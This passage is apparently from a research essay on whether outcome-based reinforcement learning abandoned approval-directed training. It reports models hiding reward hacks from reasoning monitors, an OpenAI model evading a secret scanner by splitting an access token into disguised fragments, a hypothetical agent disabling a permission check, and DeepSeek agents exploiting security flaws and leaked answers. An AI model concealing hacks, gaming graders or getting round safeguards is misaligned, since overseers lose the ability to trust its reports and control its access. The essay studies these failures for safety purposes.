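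In RLHF as InstructGPT used it, contractors' judgments shape training, but the model's later choice of what to write doesn't necessarily involve a prediction of their approval. Best-of-$n$ does involve one, because it uses a reward model to pick among $n$ responses. Since the policy can't alter a fixed reward model, this deals with the easy form of wireheading, but it does much less about the hard form. The reward model predicts how a contractor would judge a response after reading it, so a persuasive falsehood gets the rating of someone it has persuaded. To reject the falsehood as Arthur would, the evaluator would need to know what the response is meant to do, or at least that it is false.

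### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a way to judge the aim of a response. A developer could rate the reasoning as well as the answer. This would resemble internal approval-direction, in which the agent also chooses its reasoning steps because the overseer would approve of them.

Google did something like this by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the result concerns an experimental model related to Gemini 4 Argon, not the released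 system.

Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a fair measure of the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

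Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's thoughts were hidden, and the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate. This is evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Training might have produced the 26% rise in hack-like solutions even without the penalty, and this comparison doesn't rule that out.

Such a penalty can go wrong. For example, suppose an honest attempt at a task earns an average reward of 0.6, a hack earns 1, and mentioning the hack lowers the reward by 0.5.

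| What the model does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hacks and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Hacks silently | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty makes an honest attempt score higher than an open hack, as its designers would want. But a silent hack still scores higher than either, and a model that already hacks can produce one by leaving out a few sentences. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive, because training reinforces whichever attempts score best.

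The Google result is strong evidence against treating approval of a written account as approval of the reasoning behind it. The two can differ because models don't always write down everything that affects their decisions. In one set of tests by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 snapshots reasoned in writing about the grader in 30–32% of attempts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. MONA avoids this problem because its overseer rates actions, such as a set of tests, that it can inspect in full.

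The result is weaker evidence about Christiano's idea of internal approval. The penalty adjusted the Google model's probabilities after the fact, which doesn't require the model to predict anyone's approval of a reasoning step. The accidental penalty also favored silent hacks over open ones, whereas an overseer who followed Christiano's advice to keep the agent's thoughts understandable would have rated silent hacks lower.

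However, Hugh could follow the advice only if he noticed the silent hacks, and he would have relied mainly on the written reasoning to notice them. It is uncertain how far this problem extends beyond one small run. Cheng reports that Gemini models have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, so the same penalty might have had a weaker effect on other models.

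## Whether outcome-based training abandoned approval-direction

Outcome-based training usually doesn't rate a model's written reasoning. A verifier checks the result, and everything the model did to reach it gets the same reward. How far this departs from Christiano's design depends on whether the model writes a single answer or takes many actions before the check.

### Ten lines of algebra

Suppose a model solves an algebra problem in ten lines. It might write a sound solution, reach the right answer despite an unjustified step in line seven, or write nine sound lines and slip in the last one. Three judges could score these solutions as follows:

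| Judge | Sound solution | Unjustified step, right answer | Slip in the last line, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful person | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A hurried person who misses both faults | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A verifier | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each judge gives the whole ten-line solution a single score, so training works the same way whichever judge supplies the reward. The solution counts as one action, just as a response did for InstructGPT, so training on single-answer mathematics meets the test of choosing action by action equally well.

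The rating itself has changed more. The verifier catches the slip that the hurried person missed, and the reference answer may reflect more careful thought than a contractor gives to a comparison. But that thought went into the problem, and nobody considered this particular solution. An overseer with a few hours would mark the solution down for line seven. The verifier captures most of what a considered rating would contain if a user needs only the number, but it leaves out the most important part if a student needs to learn the method.

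### Ten actions by a coding agent

Suppose an agent has ten actions to repair a billing program. It sees the computer's response after each one, so these are separate actions, unlike lines of algebra. After the tenth, a verifier runs the program's tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass.

At action six, a permission check stops the agent from opening a file. If the agent turns off the check, the tests eventually pass 90% of the time. If it asks the user for access, they pass only 60% of the time, because the user may not reply. An overseer would rate turning off the check 0.1 and asking 0.8.

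The earlier actions earn no rewards of their own. Without a discount, training adjusts action six to increase

$$r_6+r_7+r_8+r_9+r_{10}=r_{10}$$

| What training counts at action six | Turn off the check | Ask the user | Action that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final result | 0.9 | 0.6 | Turn off the check |
| The overseer's rating | 0.1 | 0.8 | Ask |
| The final result plus a quarter of the rating | 0.925 | 0.8 | Turn off the check |

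Training on the result favours turning off the check because of what the agent can do afterwards, and Christiano's definition excludes that kind of reason. If two of eight attempts pass and training uses the group comparison from *DeepSeekMath*, every action in a successful attempt gets the same advantage of 1.73, so turning off the check gets as much credit as the repair.

Shortening the horizon to one would not be enough to fix this, because only the tenth action has a reward and the agent would learn nothing about the other nine until someone rated them. Long tasks fail the test because of how training assigns credit, regardless of who or what judges the result, so replacing the verifier with a person who judges the finished repair wouldn't fix it either. The Atari agents of 2017 learned from human preferences and still failed the same test.

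| Christiano's test | Verifier and a single answer | Verifier and a long agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Choice action by action | Passes if the response is the action | Fails, because each action gets credit for the final result |
| A considered rating | Fails, though the reference answer may reflect careful thought | Fails, because the tests examine only the end state |
| An overseer who can be strengthened | Partly, since developers can write better checks | Partly, for the same reason |
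| A decision rule that consults predicted approval | Training doesn't require it | Training doesn't require it |
| Approval-direction of internal steps | Absent unless developers add it | Absent unless developers add it |

Outcome-based training may have brought models closer to Arthur on only one test, the decision rule. The late o3 snapshot that Højmark and colleagues studied acted on its beliefs about its grader, though not on an overseer's considered opinion.

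### Which rewards developers use now

DeepSeek's current training process, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), begins by training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming. Each specialist learns from examples and then through reinforcement learning. Where a task is easy to check, simple rules or test cases supply the reward.

For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek has dropped the usual reward model, which needs extensive human annotation. The model being trained now judges its own answers using rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a good response. Reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging, and DeepSeek found that a small, varied set of human annotations was enough. Improving the judge along with the model somewhat resembles Christiano's plan to strengthen the overseer as the agent improves. But he wanted a person in charge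 of each round, and a model that judges its own work may miss the mistakes it tends to make.

In the last stage, DeepSeek combines more than ten specialists into one model. The final model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist by making this quantity small:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

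Here $\pi_\theta$ is the final model, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, $w_i$ is that specialist's weight, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. This stage uses neither ratings nor test results. Any human approval or verified success that shaped the specialists affects the final model indirectly, through their probabilities.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports the same order of training on examples, then reinforcement learning, then distillation from specialists. DeepSeek put most of its effort into building tasks that a program can check, and credits essentially all of the model's improvement in post-training to the scale, variety and checkability of its training tasks. For coding, AI agents turn public software projects and employees' past sessions into new tasks. A solution must make certain failing tests pass and keep others passing, so the model can't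 succeed by breaking what already worked. Separate agents attempt each task, and another inspects their attempts for mistakes in the task and ways to cheat.

Employees still influence this process by reporting cases in which the model failed, which DeepSeek uses to build new training environments. Their disapproval helps determine what the model practises, while automatic checks determine which attempts training reinforces.

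Preference data is still in use elsewhere. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning", though that phrase doesn't establish how much of the data came from people or how strongly it affected the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible but keeps learned reward models for open-ended helpfulness. Lambert describes the change since 2024 as mainly a reallocation of training stages, with far more verifier-based training and the older methods reordered.

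| Kind of task | Source of the reward | What people still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and short programs | A verifier | Problems, reference answers and tests |
| Long agent tasks | Tests run in a purpose-built environment | Examples of real work and reports of failures |
| Open-ended requests, with a learned reward model | A prediction of preferences | Comparisons of responses |
| Open-ended requests, with a rubric | An AI judge | Criteria and sometimes a few annotations |

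Training can also combine different kinds of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a developer may want to reward style or length as well as correctness, even in mathematics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining verifiers for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone.

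Verifiers have therefore replaced human preferences as the main reward where results are easy to check, and supplemented them elsewhere. The separate move from human comparisons to AI judges may reduce the role of human ratings in ordinary chat more than verifiers do. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), for example, a model learned to write better fiction without any human preference data. People preferred its writing to the base model's 70.5% of the time, but their preferences were used only to evaluate the model.

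### Ratings for each step of a solution

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. Before reasoning models became common, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two on primary-school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*.

The researchers counted wrong final answers and also had people look for faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer. In one such solution, a model working out how many face masks somebody uses in two days wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, 12.

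| Training method | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions written by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, starting from a few examples | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on people's step ratings | 12.9% | 3.8% |

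For the two methods in the first rows, the model wrote 96 solutions and its most common answer was used. For the others, a reward model guided the reinforcement learning and the choice among 96 solutions. The people checking the steps disagreed too often for the difference between 3.4% and 3.8% to be meaningful.

The reward model trained on final answers agreed surprisingly often with people's step ratings, 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to good answers. In other areas, behaviour that people would reject can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting satisfaction.

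Their method for training on step ratings came closer to Arthur than standard RLHF does. It treated each step as its own episode, generated 96 candidate steps, kept the one with the highest predicted rating and continued from there. The policy then learned to imitate the chosen steps. The people whose ratings it predicted could see a reference solution and marked the first step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the answer, so their ratings took into account what had to come after a step as well as what came before it.

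In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step ratings on harder problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. They then trained a reward model to predict the probability that each step was correct, and scored each solution by multiplying these probabilities. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.98 at every step scores 0.82. If one step falls to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25, and the low probability shows where the error probably is.

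When this reward model chose among many solutions, its choice was correct on 78.2% of a set of test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, its choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two models had different training data, but training on step ratings also gave better results in a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both methods. In that comparison, the large reward model provided the labels in place of humans.

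Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. But they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and did no reinforcement learning against it. Their result is therefore little evidence of what happens when training pushes a policy toward steps that the reward model overrates.

According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek dropped step-level reward models while developing R1 because steps in general reasoning were hard to define, their correctness was hard to judge, and the policy could easily exploit a learned judge. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on such models can exploit their quirks without reasoning any better.

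Later methods often keep the step scores but remove the human judgement. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one called Math-Shepherd. To score a partial solution, a model completes it $N$ times, and the score is

$$\frac{\text{number of completions that reach the reference answer}}{N}$$

If six of eight completions from line four are correct, line four scores 0.75. A lucky guess at line four could score 1, even though a careful person would reject it. The method therefore rates each step, but it does so in hindsight, using simulated results, which puts it close to the unsafe end of the ranking by Farquhar and colleagues.

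Other methods check steps with programs. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) extracts individual claims from a model's reasoning and compares them with rules or the output of a specialised engine. This can reject a bad step that leads to a right answer, but only in areas where such checks exist. For agents that act in the world, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether an action was right, and this has to be estimated from what eventually happened.

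A process reward can come from a person's opinion, a simulated outcome or a rule. Only a person's opinion resembles approval, so a developer could return to process rewards without bringing back approval-direction.

### Rohin Shah's spectrum

In 2025, an online discussion considered the claim that AI safety researchers had once agreed to favour process-based over outcome-based reinforcement learning, and that the success of reasoning models had displaced this view. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on MONA, disputed this history. He recalled perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind, out of thousands of employees, who favoured process-based training for safety reasons. Many people at OpenAI had wanted to avoid process-based training, also for safety reasons, because it would put pressure on the model's written reasoning.

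The accidental penalty at Google later showed why that concern was reasonable. Leaving a model's reasoning unrated gives up one kind of approval, but it may help people see what the model is doing.

Shah also described process-based and outcome-based training as the ends of a spectrum. He had never objected to rewarding results on short tasks with reliable checks. He cared much more about the distinction between the two kinds of training on long, "fuzzy" tasks, where success is hard to judge. He saw signs that developers would extend outcome-based training to those tasks too, but didn't think the question was settled.

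Byrnes gives a reason to think in terms of a spectrum in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. Each step the AI proposes is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody rated. In the version of process supervision he examines, an AI could think for five hours in a way no one can follow and then propose sending an email. People audit only a small fraction of the proposals, and a simple program can carry out the rest automatically. This still counts as process-based as long as the AI can't affect the outside world while it thinks, the auditors judge a proposal without carrying it out, and training adjusts only the thinking since the previous step.

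On this view, the ten lines of algebra can be a single step, and rewarding the answer does little damage. Repairing the billing program is different because the agent acts on the world ten times before the check. Shah's position on short tasks fits the case in which outcome-based training keeps the structure of RLHF, and his worry fits the case in which individual actions are no longer rated. In June 2026 he said that developers were running reinforcement learning over a week at most, which he expected to teach models to grab short-term reward rather than to form ambitious long-term goals. An agent can still take many unrated actions in a week.

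### When every action looks acceptable

The spectrum assumes that a person can judge an action well without seeing its result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case in which this is difficult. OpenAI was testing an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, and paused access after it repeatedly got around its restrictions.

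In one task, the model tried to retrieve successful solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments that the program rejoined when it ran. A reviewer who saw only the line storing one fragment might have approved it.

OpenAI concluded that monitoring individual actions "no longer suffices" to track the goal of a long run. It built a monitor that reviews a run in progress and can pause it so the user can look more closely. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

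The post is about safeguards during use, not rewards in training, so it isn't evidence that outcome-based training caused the behaviour. It does count against a simple form of approval in which an overseer sees each action in isolation. Hugh could judge actions better if he saw the blocked attempt, the fragments and the model's comments, in which it openly explained that it was avoiding the scanner. He would still be rating one action at a time, but with the information he needs according to Christiano's two-box argument. He could still rate a disguised fragment highly if he misunderstood its purpose.

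### Whether developers abandoned anything

The main argument against the word "abandonment" is that RLHF never had much of the approval-directed design, so developers couldn't have given up a considered overseer or a decision rule they hadn't used. Many also kept preference training after adding verifiers, and Shah's recollection suggests that few had ever committed to process-based training.

In 2015, Christiano was willing to have some attempts judged by their results, which also supports this argument. A short mathematics problem with a known answer suits this kind of judgment, though he had a human judge in mind, the operator.

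These points show that developers did not abandon approval-directed agents, but the move to outcome-based training did lose one relevant feature of RLHF. RLHF reinforced a strategy only if it scored well on a prediction of human judgement, while training with a verifier reinforces any strategy that works.

Byrnes warns that outcome-based training can reinforce slightly harmful actions that nobody notices. For example, an agent might obtain access it shouldn't have and do better at its task as a result. Training on that result reinforces the behaviour, so the agent may do it more often, more skilfully and less visibly. If training rewards only what people think of a proposed step before the agent carries it out, any benefit from the harmful action can't reinforce it. The agent may still learn to make its proposals look better than they are, which Byrnes considers less dangerous.

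This protection could make an AI less capable. A person who judges proposals in advance will mark down good ideas that they don't understand, and Byrnes thinks the loss of ability could be so large that a very advanced AI would achieve nothing significant. He thinks this because he expects such an AI to learn somewhat as a human brain does, and he says his estimate may not apply to language models. But even a much smaller loss would help explain why developers prefer to reward results.

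The size of the loss also depends on how well RLHF's filter worked. For single answers, it often let persuasive errors through, and a good verifier is usually better at catching wrong answers. For long agent tasks, developers mostly hadn't built such a filter, because standard RLHF rated single responses. "Abandonment" therefore exaggerates the change, but developers did extend training to these tasks without adding ratings for the intermediate actions.

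DeepSeek's experience shows how this gap can matter. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that agents often attempted reward hacking during training. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws, and some obtained leaked answers from servers meant to supply software packages. A person asked to approve those actions beforehand would presumably have refused. DeepSeek instead restricted what the agents could reach and counted an attempt as a failure if the agent crashed its environment.

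Uesato and colleagues described the limit of this kind of remedy in 2022. Developers can penalise or block the bad strategies they detect, but those may be only the easiest to notice. Outcome-based training can keep reinforcing the others as long as they work.
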